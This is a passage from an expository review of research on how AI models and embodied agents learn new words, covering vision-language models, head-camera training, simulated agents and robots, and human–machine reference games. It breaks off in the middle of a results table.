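Frozen was at best slightly better than chance at naming new things from example pictures. With two new names, it gave the right one 53% of the time after one picture of each thing and 59% after five, against 50% by chance. With five names, it did no better than guessing. The researchers also showed it a picture containing both things and asked questions that used the new words. Its answers were exactly right 1.6% of the time with no example pictures and 7.9% with five of each thing. A version trained without seeing the pictures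 never got above 1.3%, so the pictures did help.

Frozen is now history. Later models typically use many more vectors for each picture, but many still follow the same basic plan.

### When a name could mean several things

Frozen's lessons left little doubt about what each name referred to. *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made the referent ambiguous, as in Quine's story about the rabbit. Each puzzle had six computer-drawn pictures described in made-up words, then a seventh picture with five possible descriptions. For example, a green cylinder might be "daxy tufa" and a magenta cylinder "hally tufa". Comparing them suggests that "tufa" means cylinder and "daxy" means green.

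The nine kinds of puzzle covered shapes, colors, materials, whole objects, two-word phrases, numbers, positions, using known position words to learn names, and working out what someone meant by pointing at an object. People averaged 74%, while the best vision-language model, a small version of Flamingo, averaged 41%, and guessing would give 20%. The gap was widest when every picture had three objects and three names, in no particular order. People scored 79% on those puzzles, while Flamingo did no better than guessing.

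GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so the researchers gave it accurate written descriptions of the pictures, and it averaged 63%. It could solve many puzzles by matching "daxy" with the word "green", which Jiang and colleagues compare to translation. The descriptions also included only selected features of the scene, which removed much of the ambiguity.

### Sixty-one hours from one child's head camera

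Everyday life is messier than these puzzles and has no captions. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours, about 1% of his waking time, which gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

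The model had two networks, one that turned a frame into a vector and one that did the same for an utterance. Training moved the vectors for a frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and moved mismatched pairs apart. In a follow-up, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula for matching frame i to its own utterance:

match = exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)

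Here v is a frame's vector, u is an utterance's vector, and the sum covers all the utterances in the batch. The number τ (0.07 in this study) controls how much small differences matter. As with attention, the result is a share between 0 and 1. Training raises the right utterance's share for each frame, and the right frame's share for each utterance.

Over many examples, the vector for "ball" moves closest to frames with balls, much as children can learn "cup" by hearing it in different situations. The method fails when two things keep appearing together. The child's family mostly said "hand" while he was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" to sand.

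To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures and had it choose the picture whose vector was closest to the word's. One test used 22 words, with frames from the child's recordings as the pictures. The other used 64 words, with photos of single objects on a white background, as in many laboratory tests of infants. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | The child's own surroundings | Objects on white |
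|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| The same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The model depended on words being spoken while the things they named were in view. When the researchers broke that connection, it learned almost nothing (second row). It had no built-in rule that words name whole objects or that each thing has one name. So simple association is enough to learn some nouns from a small sample of one child's life, which is evidence against the view that word learning can't start without such rules.

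The model's knowledge of those nouns was limited. In the white-background test, it scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 words, whereas a child who knows "ball" should recognize one in a photo. Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, also noted that the model struggled in unfamiliar scenes, and suggested that association is a good start but may not be enough to learn a word fully.

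Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that it was the first to train a model to learn words "through the eyes and ears of a single child". The ears are an exaggeration, because the model received typed words with the boundaries already marked. It also learned from still frames, which makes verbs harder, and went over the same recordings many times. Vong and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also point out that the model benefited from the child's own choices about where to look and what to pick up, although it couldn't make any choices itself. (Whether acting helps a machine learn words is a separate question.)

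In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on speech alone. Instead of using the original audio from recordings made in eight children's homes, they had a computer voice read out the transcripts, which removed the background noise. The model worked through this speech day by day, with some replay of earlier days, and learned sequences that recurred. It picked up thousands of words, but only as sound patterns, because it had no pictures to connect them to.

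### More children and better vision

Vong and Lake trained separate models on recordings from three children, including the first, in case the first child was unusually easy to learn from. On a new four-picture test with 41 words, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from a child whose recordings often captured the parents discussing things that weren't in view. When the researchers trained a model on videos of the first child that didn't overlap with the test videos, it still scored 57% on the original 22 words, so it had not simply memorized the test scenes. Training on about three and a half times as much video from this child raised the original score only slightly, to 63%.

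In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out that the model has to work out from such recordings both when the named object appears and where it is in the frame. Its score on the child's own surroundings rose by 2.6 points when they designed it to focus on objects first.

The quality of the vision network mattered far more. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children, equal to about seven months of one child's waking life. They kept each vision network fixed and trained only the part that connects words to pictures. With a vision network trained on 1.7 billion internet images, the model scored 81.6% on 60 of the white-background objects. It did far worse with networks trained only on the children's videos.

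The internet-trained network did better even on frames from the children's videos, so its advantage probably isn't just that internet photos look more like the test photos than a toddler's view does. The networks trained on the children's videos could sort the white-background photos into categories almost perfectly, but they seem to have had trouble finding the relevant object in a cluttered room. Frank and colleagues conclude that learning words by association works if the learner can already see well, but their study doesn't explain how a child comes to see that well.

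Most of what the children heard was also little help. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only 10% of utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, though a human check suggested the true figure was about 16%. A model trained on just that 10% scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. A child who can tell from a parent's gaze or gesture which remarks are about something in view would have a similar advantage, but this model could not pick out those remarks itself.

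The models also improved at a different rate from children. They began to learn from very little video and then improved gradually. One-year-olds recognize few of these words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the models, but they learn them very quickly over the next year. Better memory and attention may help, and so may a growing ability to work out what other people mean. Giving the models more pairings of words and pictures doesn't reproduce this pattern.

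### New names for old objects

The head-camera models learned ordinary words by changing their weights over many examples. Tür and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a new name from one picture in its context. Of their 90 objects, 30 were familiar, such as the chair called a "blomwich", 30 were hybrids and 30 resembled nothing real. The researchers made the pictures with an image generator and altered each one in 11 ways, by up to 20 steps. Each step built on the one before, so an animal might keep losing parts until little of it was left. This produced 19,176 images.

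The study tested five models: Qwen-2 VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B, Molmo-2 8B, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first test, each model saw the original object labelled with its new name, along with four similar-looking pictures that had ordinary one-word captions. It then had to name an altered picture of the object. All five models used the new name most often for wholly new objects and least often for familiar ones, with hybrids in between. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to keep using the ordinary name, while Gemini used the new names most often.

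Tür and colleagues compare this with mutual exclusivity in children. But calling the chair a "chair" doesn't show that a model failed to learn "blomwich", because the instruction asked which name best described the picture, and "chair" is a good answer. The researchers also measured the probability that the three open models gave to each new name. It too was low for familiar objects, so the preference for old names wasn't limited to the words the models wrote. A test that told the model to use only names from the lesson would show more clearly whether it had learned them.

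### Calling too many things a dax

Learning a name also means learning which things it doesn't apply to. Applying a word too broadly, as when a child calls a wolf "dog", is called overextension. To test for it, Tür and colleagues showed the models an original object and an altered version side by side and asked them to rate their agreement that both could have the new name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty adults answered the same question about 800 pairs, with three people judging each pair.

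People and models agreed about which changes mattered most. Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings much more than changing the color or background did, in line with the shape bias. For individual kinds of change, the correlation between people's ratings and a model's ranged from about 0.69 for Idefics to 0.93 for GPT-4o Mini, where 1 means they ranked the pictures in the same order.

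The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, but most models still accepted the name for damaged objects that people mostly rejected. After ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, on the side of rejecting the name. Most models' ratings responded to the damage but stayed between 4 and 6, on the side of accepting it.

People also became stricter about new objects than familiar ones. By the last step, they rated altered new objects two points lower on average than altered familiar ones, while the models' ratings were about the same for both. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think a familiar kind of thing has an identity beneath its appearance, so a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. A simpler explanation is that people have seen many dogs and know how much they vary, but have seen only one example of the new object.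 Either way, the models' ratings seem to depend mostly on how similar the two pictures look.

Some of the overextension may come from a tendency to agree. The researchers checked this on only one model, Qwen-2 VL, by giving it 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asking the same question. It most often answered 3, which is mild disagreement, but in 30% of cases it answered 6, usually when the second object was entirely new. This seriously weakens the rating test, because a model that accepts one name for two unrelated objects may not be using what it learned about the first.

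The researchers also inspected 100 of the pictures with more complex alterations and judged 18 to be faulty. The models were small or have since been superseded, so the results don't show how far today's best models overextend a new name.

### Learning what is not a dax

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon. A model saw one example of a new concept and a few pictures that were not examples, then decided whether another picture fitted. The researchers labeled the pictures only as positive or negative and gave the concept no name. Carey and Bartlett's teachers also gave children a negative example when they said "not the red one".

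A counterexample narrows the possibilities in a precise way. Let V(I⁺) be the set of features in the positive picture and V(Iⱼ⁻) the set in counterexample j. A possible concept h is any group of features from the positive picture that doesn't appear complete in a counterexample:

h ⊆ V(I⁺), h ≠ ∅, and h ⊈ V(Iⱼ⁻) for every j

Suppose the positive picture shows a cat-shaped, wooden, striped animal. Its three features can form seven concepts, from "striped" alone to all three together. A counterexample showing a horse-shaped, wooden, striped animal rules out "wooden", "striped" and "wooden and striped". The four remaining concepts all include the cat shape.

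The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on pictures that fitted the concept and pictures that didn't, so always answering no would score 50%. Given only the labeled pictures, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71% and Gemini 4 Argon 75%. The scores rose to 89% and 90% when the researchers told the models that shape, texture and pattern were the features to consider and that only one feature defined the concept. Ogata and colleagues conclude that even leading models have trouble working out which possibilities to consider.

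That conclusion is a little harsh, because the extra instruction also removed an ambiguity. In the example above, a cat-shaped metal animal with spots fits the concept "cat-shaped" but not "cat-shaped and wooden", and the counterexample doesn't show which concept is meant. A person could reasonably choose either, and the researchers didn't test people. The higher scores better show what the models can do when the lesson has only one right answer. Both models did best when shape defined the concept (94% and 96%) and worst when pattern did (81% and 82%).

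Most of the smaller open models scored close to chance even with the instruction. To find out why, the researchers replaced the pictures with correct lists of their features. InternVL3.5 38B then scored 96%, compared with 68% using its own lists, so its main problem was identifying the features in the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B scored only 78% with the correct lists, so it also had trouble using the counterexamples.

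A second set of tests used photos of 297 species, almost all of them animals, from articles published since 2025, so the models had probably seen little about them in training. Given one photo of the species and three counterexamples, GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 86% and Gemini 4 Argon 85%. When the other animals came from the same broad division of the animal kingdom, such as animals with backbones, they scored 98% and 93%. When the other animals belonged to the same genus, both models scored 76%. Telling close relatives apart can depend on a small detail such as a barbel, the whisker-like organ near some fishes' mouths, and a model that misses the detail in the first photo can't learn that it distinguishes the species.

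## Does acting in a world help a machine learn words?

The models in these tests could only look at the photos they received. A toddler can also pick up the dax, turn it over and drop it in a box. An embodied agent, which perceives and acts through a real or simulated body, can do some of this too. Researchers have trained several such agents to follow instructions, and the results give some idea of what acting might add to word learning.

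### Learning words from rewards

Hill, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put an agent in a simulated room with two rotating objects at the far end (*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, 2017). The agent received one word, such as "pencil", and had 100 steps to bump into the matching object. It gained 10 points for the right object, lost 10 for the wrong one and got nothing if time ran out. This kind of trial-and-error learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning.

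The agent's weights started out random, so it had to learn to see and steer as well as learn what the words meant. It learned 56 words: 40 for shapes, 10 for colors and a few for patterns, shades and directions. It learned them slowly at first and then much faster, as toddlers often do.

Some of the early delay came from learning to move around. To find out whether knowing words helped too, the researchers compared an agent that had already learned two words with one that had learned 20. Both could see and steer, but the agent that knew 20 words learned new ones faster. An agent also learned the 40 shape words sooner when the researchers started with two and gradually added more than when they gave it all 40 at once.

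The same agent could develop a shape bias or a color bias, depending on the words it was learning. The researchers used "dax" only for black pencils, then offered the agent a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents also learning eight color words preferred the fork, whether or not they were learning eight shape words too. An agent learning 20 shape words and no color words preferred the pencil. This supports the view that children's shape bias can come from the words they hear, but it doesn't show that this is what happens in children.

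As Hill and colleagues acknowledge, the agent could not fast-map. It needed many rewarded attempts to learn "dax", just as it did for "pencil".

Rewards alone weren't always enough even for slow learning. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) used a similar room and 59 words, and their agent learned nothing from reward alone after millions of episodes. A reward is a single number at the end of a long series of movements, so it carries little information about which movement or which part of the view mattered. The agent learned once it also had to make predictions along the way, such as what it would see after its next move and which instruction fitted the current view. The two agents had different networks and time limits, so it isn't clear why only this one needed the predictions.

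Hermann and colleagues also trained the agent on about 90% of the possible color-shape pairs, such as "blue ladder", and it understood the remaining pairs. It did so even when it had never received a color or shape word by itself, so it must have worked out what each word contributed to the pair. An agent that had learned "larger" and "smaller" with some shapes applied them almost perfectly to others, but it was less reliable when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colors.

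### A memory for names

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) built an agent that could use a new name after one introduction. Each episode took place in a simulated room with three household objects, such as a cup, a vase and a teddy bear.

In the discovery phase, the agent explored the room. When the agent fixed its view on an object, the program displayed a sentence such as "This is a dax". Once the agent had found all three names, or 30 seconds had passed, the program moved the agent and the objects to new positions. In the instruction phase, the program displayed a command such as "Pick up a dax". The agent received a reward of 1 if it lifted the right object, and the episode ended if it lifted a wrong one. It also received 0.1 for each object it visited in the discovery phase.

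The program shuffled the names for every episode. A cup might be called a "dax" in one episode and a "blicket" in the next, so the agent couldn't succeed by storing a fixed meaning for "dax" in its weights. It had to remember which object it had been looking at when the name appeared.

The researchers designed a memory for this, which they based on the dual-coding theory of human memory. At each step j, it stored a vector for the words on display, lⱼ, and filed the vector for the current view, vⱼ, under it. When the agent read "Pick up a dax", it computed a query q and compared it with all the stored words:

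similarity to memory j = (q · lⱼ) / (|q| × |lⱼ|)

The bars denote a vector's length, so dividing by the two lengths leaves only a comparison of direction, which gives 1 when the vectors point the same way. The memory then returned the views stored with the closest matches, with more weight on the closer ones. The command therefore brought back what the agent had seen when it read "This is a dax", and the agent could look for the same thing in the rearranged room.

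The table compares this design with three others after a billion steps of training. A recurrent network carries a running summary of the images and text it has received from one step to the next. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, has attention heads that can use information from earlier steps.

| Design | Rewards alone | Rewards plus reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 33% | 61% |
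| Recurrent network with a memory that merges words and views | 34% | 64% |
| Transformer | 32% | 98% |
| Dual-coding memory | 33% | 98% |

Picking an object at random would give 33%, so no design learned anything useful from rewards alone. In the last column, each network was also trained to reconstruct the current picture and words from its internal state, which pushed it to keep details it would need later. The 61% and 64% figures are averages over five training runs whose results varied widely.

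The transformer probably did as well as the dual-coding memory because its attention heads can learn to use words as keys and views as values. But it needed more memory. When the researchers limited both designs to a memory of 100 steps, about the length of an episode for a well-trained agent, the dual-coding memory still scored 98%, while the transformer fell to 73%.

### Beyond the training room

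Hill and colleagues then froze the weights of the agent with dual-coding memory and tested it with more objects in the room. It succeeded about 70% of the time with five objects instead of three, and about 50% of the time with eight. Guessing would give 20% and 12.5%, so the agent was still using the names, but it had partly adapted to always seeing three objects. Training with more objects reduced the problem.

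After training on 20 objects, the agent learned the names of ten new ones almost perfectly. It did much worse only when every training episode had used the same three objects, a boat, a book and a bottle.

Extending a name to another member of the same category was harder. The agent might see an object called a dax and then have to pick up a different object of the same kind. It succeeded 55% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When the researchers changed the training so that it always required this step, the score on new categories rose to 88%. The agent's ability to extend names therefore depended mostly on practice at that particular task.

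The agent could also follow instructions that combined a new name with words it already knew, such as "Put the dax on the bed". It did this almost perfectly after practicing with new names in both lifting and putting tasks. When it had practiced with new names only in lifting tasks, and had learned "put", "box" and "bed" with ordinary names, it made more mistakes but still did much better than chance. SHRDLU passed a similar test with "steeple", but Winograd had written its knowledge of the other words by hand.

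The results were weaker in a second simulated world, where the agent had to choose between two objects. The dual-coding agent averaged 80% on familiar objects and 65% on new ones, while guessing would average 50%. The agent mastered the original task in only two of five training runs, so its score on new objects is weak evidence that the skill carried over.

### Ten million rounds of practice

The agent could learn a new name from one introduction, but only after a billion steps of training. At about 100 steps per episode, that is roughly ten million episodes, nearly all of them rounds of the same game.

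A two-year-old who hands over the dax has had practice too, since adults have named many things for her. But she got it in many different situations, usually without a reward for the right answer, and nobody had her practise the test itself. The agent's success shows that a network can learn to fast-map, but not that it can do so after anything like a child's experience, or that children acquire the skill in the same way. The same difficulty applies to Minnow, the method used to train language models to work out missing words.

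Children have to remember new names, though two-year-olds often forget one within five minutes. The agent did not need to remember a name even that long, because "dax" would probably mean something else in the next episode. The researchers suggest that replaying stored pairs of words and views could help an agent learn names permanently, but they left this for later work.

Without the small reward for visiting objects, the agent rarely gathered the names it needed and couldn't learn the task. The researchers then replaced this reward with one for novelty, which the agent earned when the current words or view were unlike anything in its memory. With dual-coding memory, a new name counted as novel even when the view had hardly changed, and the agent learned to go around the room collecting names. It didn't learn to do this with the memory that merged words and views.

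### Curious robots

In 2025, Prasanna Vijayaraghavan and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) studied the same issue with a robot arm. They trained a network on video of the arm moving colored blocks, the angles of its joints, and commands such as "put red on blue", all together. OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* explains that the network had to predict the video and joint angles from the command, or the command from what it sensed.

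The largest training set had 40 combinations of five colors and eight verb phrases. With fewer combinations, the network made larger errors, especially on new combinations of familiar words. It learned "red" better from red blocks in many different actions than from many examples of one action.

In that study, the network learned from examples of the right movements. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) instead let a simulated robot find out for itself what its movements did. The robot looked like a small truck with a crane, and it had a 16 × 16 pixel camera and sensors for touch and arm position. Its vocabulary had six verbs or verb phrases (such as "watch" and "push left"), six colors and five shapes, which together make 180 commands. The researchers trained it on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

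The robot received a reward when it carried out a command. If it did something else that matched one of the possible commands, a second "voice" named what it had done. For example, if the robot was told to watch the red cone but pushed the blue pole to the left, it received the words "push left blue pole". It could therefore learn from actions that earned no reward.

The researchers also rewarded the robot for curiosity. For each step, the total was:

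reward = task reward + η × D(q ‖ p) + α × H

p describes what the robot expected before its latest sensation, q describes its revised estimate afterward, and D measures how much the estimate changed. If p and q are bell curves with the same spread σ and centers a distance m apart, D is m²/(2σ²), so doubling m quadruples this bonus. H rewards variety in the robot's movements, and η and α set how much the two bonuses count. Training also improves the robot's predictions, so an action stops being rewarding once the robot can predict its effects.

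Robots that were curious about everything, including what the second voice would say, carried out 85% of the commands they had never practiced. Robots curious only about what they saw, touched and felt in their arms did worse, and robots without curiosity did worse still. According to OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, the curious robots learned in half the time. Halfway through training, they also kept knocking things over, although no command required it.

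The robots learned "watch" first, then "be near", and later how to touch or push things. This order makes sense, because a robot has to find an object before it can push it. They also learned to follow practiced commands before they could handle new combinations.

Theodore Tinker, the study's first author, told OIST that the robots achieved "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language". They combined words in new ways, which copying alone can't explain. But they learned their 17 words and phrases slowly, over 60,000 rounds of training, and nobody tested whether they could learn another from a single lesson. The senior author, Jun Tani, was more cautious and said that the robots do not think like children.

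Vocabulary size seemed to matter a lot. When the researchers used a smaller vocabulary that allowed only 48 commands, success on new combinations fell from 85% to 25%. They attribute the drop to having fewer ways to combine words. But they always trained on a third of the possible commands, so the robots with the smaller vocabulary also practiced only 16 commands instead of 60. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a larger vocabulary from the effect of more varied practice.

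### Exceptions learned, lost and regained

English-speaking children often say "went" at first, switch to "goed" when they pick up the usual past-tense rule, and later return to "went". Tinker and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by swapping the meanings of two commands and leaving the rest unchanged. The robot earned its reward for "watch magenta pillar" only by going near the green pole, and for "be near green pole" only by watching the magenta pillar.

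Seven of the ten robots got better at the swapped commands, then worse, then better again. Midway through training, a robot's internal state for "watch magenta pillar" resembled its states for the other "watch" commands, as if it were following the general rule. In one robot that recovered, that state later moved close to its states for the "be near" commands. When the researchers trained robots without the swap, all ten improved steadily on the same two commands.

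The recovery was often incomplete. At the end of training, the robots succeeded on the swapped commands 49% of the time on average, with individual robots ranging from 15% to 90%. The pattern also doesn't depend on having a body. The researchers point out that neural networks that learned only the past tenses of verbs had shown it decades earlier.

*Science Advances* published the study in July 2026. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, reported that the robot made "toddler grammar slip-ups". The robot misjudged which action a command called for, but it couldn't make grammatical mistakes because it never produced a sentence.

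### Explaining a staircase to a robot

A person can also teach a robot what a word means by explaining it. *Building and Learning Structures in a Situated Blocks World* (Perera, Allen and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that a person taught by talking with it about real blocks on a table. Two depth cameras tracked the blocks, and an animated figure on a screen spoke for the program.

The researchers showed a user some arrangements that belonged to a class of structures and some that didn't. The user had to work out the rule and teach it to the program. In one conversation, the user first said "the bottom row must be at least 2", which the program didn't understand. It accepted "The bottom row has at least 2 blocks", then asked how wide the structure could be and where the top block could go. The user answered that the width could be at most five and that the top block was always on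 the left.

When the user then built an example, the program judged it correct and listed the three conditions it met. The program had not seen that arrangement before, so it was applying the rule to a new case. It could also learn what a staircase, an L shape or a U shape was. To check a rule, it generated random arrangements until one met all the conditions, then showed the user a picture of it.

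The program did no statistical learning. As with SHRDLU, its designers had supplied concepts such as "row", "height" and "on top of", and the teacher combined them in a lesson. The program mostly had difficulty understanding English. In an early trial, three people gave lessons to what they thought was the program while a researcher secretly produced its replies. Perera and colleagues later ran the program on the 90 sentences they had used. It analyzed the grammar of 89% correctly and derived the intended condition from 90% of those, or about 80% of the total. It often failed on phrases such as "the second column".

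People can teach a procedure in much the same way. The robot in Maas and Suppes's *Natural-Language Interface for an Instructable Robot* (1983) was a program whose world was a grid of written digits. It started with simple procedures, such as looking at a number and remembering it. A teacher could combine these into column addition by telling the robot, for example, to keep looking at the next spot down, adding and remembering, until it reached a bar. Maas and Suppes considered their program more limited than SHRDLU in most respects but better suited to being taught new procedures.

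These lessons required very little action. The blocks-world program had no arm, so a person had to place blocks for it. It learned a general rule because the user stated the rule in words, whereas the Okinawa robots had to learn through practice how words combine.

### SIMA 2 and Gemini Robotics 2

Newer agents start with a language model that can already use a huge number of words. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Gemini to play video games. The model works from the screen image and controls a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. The researchers trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, supplemented with its own practice.

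SIMA 1 learned language from scratch and knew only the words in the descriptions of its training games. Its successor, SIMA 2, could follow instructions unlike any in its game training. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. Its game training used only English instructions, but it could also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese. It interpreted emojis of an ax and a tree as a request to chop down a tree.

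SIMA 2 also coped with unfamiliar games. Neither agent had trained on Minecraft, but SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks of 26 of the 50 kinds tested there, while SIMA 1 did so for only two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game also new to both, SIMA 1 struggled to recognize a campfire because it looked different from those in its training games, but SIMA 2 spotted one in the distance and walked up to it. In another game, SIMA 2 read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out how to use a suction tool.

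These tests involved new wordings, worlds and tools, but SIMA 2 learned no new words in them. "Ripe tomato" was an unusual way to describe the color red, and Gemini had already learned what a campfire was. SIMA 2 later improved at a fixed set of ASKA tasks by practicing while another Gemini model scored its attempts. The instructions for those tasks, such as "Gather the berries", also used familiar words.

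*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system for real robots that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. One model turns images and instructions into movements. It can make a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. A second model plans longer tasks, which Parada says allows robots to "generalize to novel situations and goals". The announcement gives no figures for this generalization and reports no test of a word that was new to the model.

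Google DeepMind (2026) also describes tests of a smaller version that runs on the robot itself, using new scenes, instructions and actions, including tasks outside its training data. But a new instruction can consist entirely of familiar words, so a good result wouldn't show that the robot could learn a new word such as "dax". Someone could test that by showing the robot an unfamiliar object, naming the object once, moving it among other objects and asking for it by name, as in the simulated room. The robot might well succeed, since Gemini models can learn something from a single picture in their context.

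### Separating acting from seeing and reading

To isolate the effect of acting, researchers could let one agent explore a room and train another on a recording of everything the first one saw, read and did. The two would have the same information, but only the first would have chosen what to try. They could then teach both agents a made-up word, such as "dax", and ask them to find the dax in a picture, so that poor movement wouldn't lower the second agent's score. None of these studies made this comparison.

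Machines can learn the names of objects without acting. CLIP and the head-camera models did, although the head-camera models benefited from the actions of the children who wore the cameras.

In the 2020 DeepMind experiment, all the agents acted in their world, but they performed no better than chance until they also had to reconstruct what they saw and read. Moving around may have helped by showing them each object from several angles. When Hill and colleagues let the agent retrieve several stored views instead of one, it became better at handling new objects and extending names to other members of a category. But a video from a camera circling the object could provide the same views.

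The comparison between curious and less curious robots comes closest to testing the effect of acting. The robots had the same bodies, commands and world, and differed only in what the researchers rewarded them for exploring. This is good evidence that a learner's choices affect how quickly it learns. But the curious robots also had different experiences, and probably received the names of a wider range of actions. A robot trained on recordings of those experiences might have learned just as well.

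Tinker and colleagues also argue that learning through curiosity is more powerful than learning from examples of the right movements. They compare their curious robots, which scored 85% on new combinations after training on only a third of the possible ones, with their group's earlier robot arm, which scored 71% after training on 80%. But the two studies used different robots and tasks, and the curious robots had a larger vocabulary, so the difference in scores could have several causes.

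The results for SIMA 2 mostly concern the opposite question, whether knowing words helps a machine act. It probably does, since SIMA 2 followed far more varied instructions than SIMA 1, although the two agents also differed in other ways. Knowing words wasn't enough by itself. Without game training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7%. Game training also reduced the small model's scores in other subjects, by 8% of their starting value in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. None of these tests measured word learning, so they don't show whether playing the games made SIMA 2 better or worse at it.

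Acting seems most likely to help with words for actions and directions. When Hill and colleagues examined their 2017 agent, they found that it relied much less on the visual part of its network for "left" and "right" than for the names of shapes and colors. They concluded that it had connected "left" and "right" more to its movements than to what it saw. But "left" in that room meant whichever object was on the left, so the agent could follow the instruction without identifying anything. The result is therefore weak evidence that a machine has to move to learn the word.

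## Can a person and a machine settle on a name together?

Someone who teaches the word "dax" already knows what it means, and the learner has to find out. But people also make up names as they talk. Two mechanics who keep reaching for the same odd part might first call it "the bracket with the bent end" and by the afternoon call it "the elbow", though neither taught the other that name.

### Shapes without names

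Psychologists study this with reference games, in which one player describes an item so that another can pick it out. The items are often tangrams, figures made by arranging the same seven flat pieces in different ways. Many look vaguely like a person or an animal, but they have no agreed names.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe a version that many later researchers adapted. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 tangrams on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures in different orders.

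First descriptions tend to be long. In one that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote from the experiment, the director said that a figure "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs", then explained where its feet were. Over later rounds, partners shorten the description to a name they both use, and they make fewer mistakes. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, cites Zhao and Conwell's analysis of games that people played by typing, in which accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds.

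Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that speaker and listener work together to refer to something. The speaker offers a phrase, and the listener accepts it, questions it or suggests another. The listener can accept it simply by letting the conversation continue. Sometimes the listener supplies the name. In one of their examples, a speaker gets stuck after "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener offers "tentworms", and the speaker agrees.

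In 1996, Brennan and Clark called the resulting agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to one pair, and it covers how to think of the thing as well as what to call it. One pair might see a shape as an ice skater, while another sees it as someone kicking a ball. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports that pacts also carry over to shapes a pair has never discussed, so partners seem to settle on a way of describing things, not just a list of labels.

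Settling on a name is therefore different from learning one. A learner given a definition of "dax" has a right answer to recover, but players in a reference game start without one. Each player has to work out what this partner will recognize, remember what worked, and judge how much to leave out next time. The name they settle on can be useless to anyone else. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) records a game in which one person called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time". A newcomer could see all the baskets and understand every word without knowing which one was meant.

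### Early models followed names but didn't shorten them

The first tests of this in chatbots that could process images used models that are now outdated, but they separated two skills. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in games with four similar photos. When GPT-4 was the listener and received messages from recorded human games, it became more accurate as the messages got shorter, much as people do.

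As speakers, none of the models shortened their messages unless told to, and three, including GPT-4, wrote longer ones as the game went on. When told to be brief, the stronger models wrote less but kept changing their words, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They behaved like people only when the instructions told them both to shorten their messages and to reuse their earlier words.

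Models could also score well without working together as people do. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players work out which photos they both have. Human pairs averaged 16.6 points out of 18, using 338 words over 74 turns. Pairs of GPT-4.1 averaged 15.0 points, but used 800 words over 15 turns. GPT-4.1 also gained some points by copying its partner's answers in games where the same answers were right for both players.

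### GPT-5 with people and with itself

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 instances and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams that looked roughly like people. In each round, the director sent a description of one figure, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw the correct one. They swapped roles after every round. Each figure was the target once in every block of ten rounds, so each pair described it five times.

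The 109 people who completed the experiment did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. GPT-5 received the same instructions, plus rules for formatting its answers.

| | Correct in first block | Correct by the end | Words per message at first | Words per message at the end | Descriptions based on a likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 68% |
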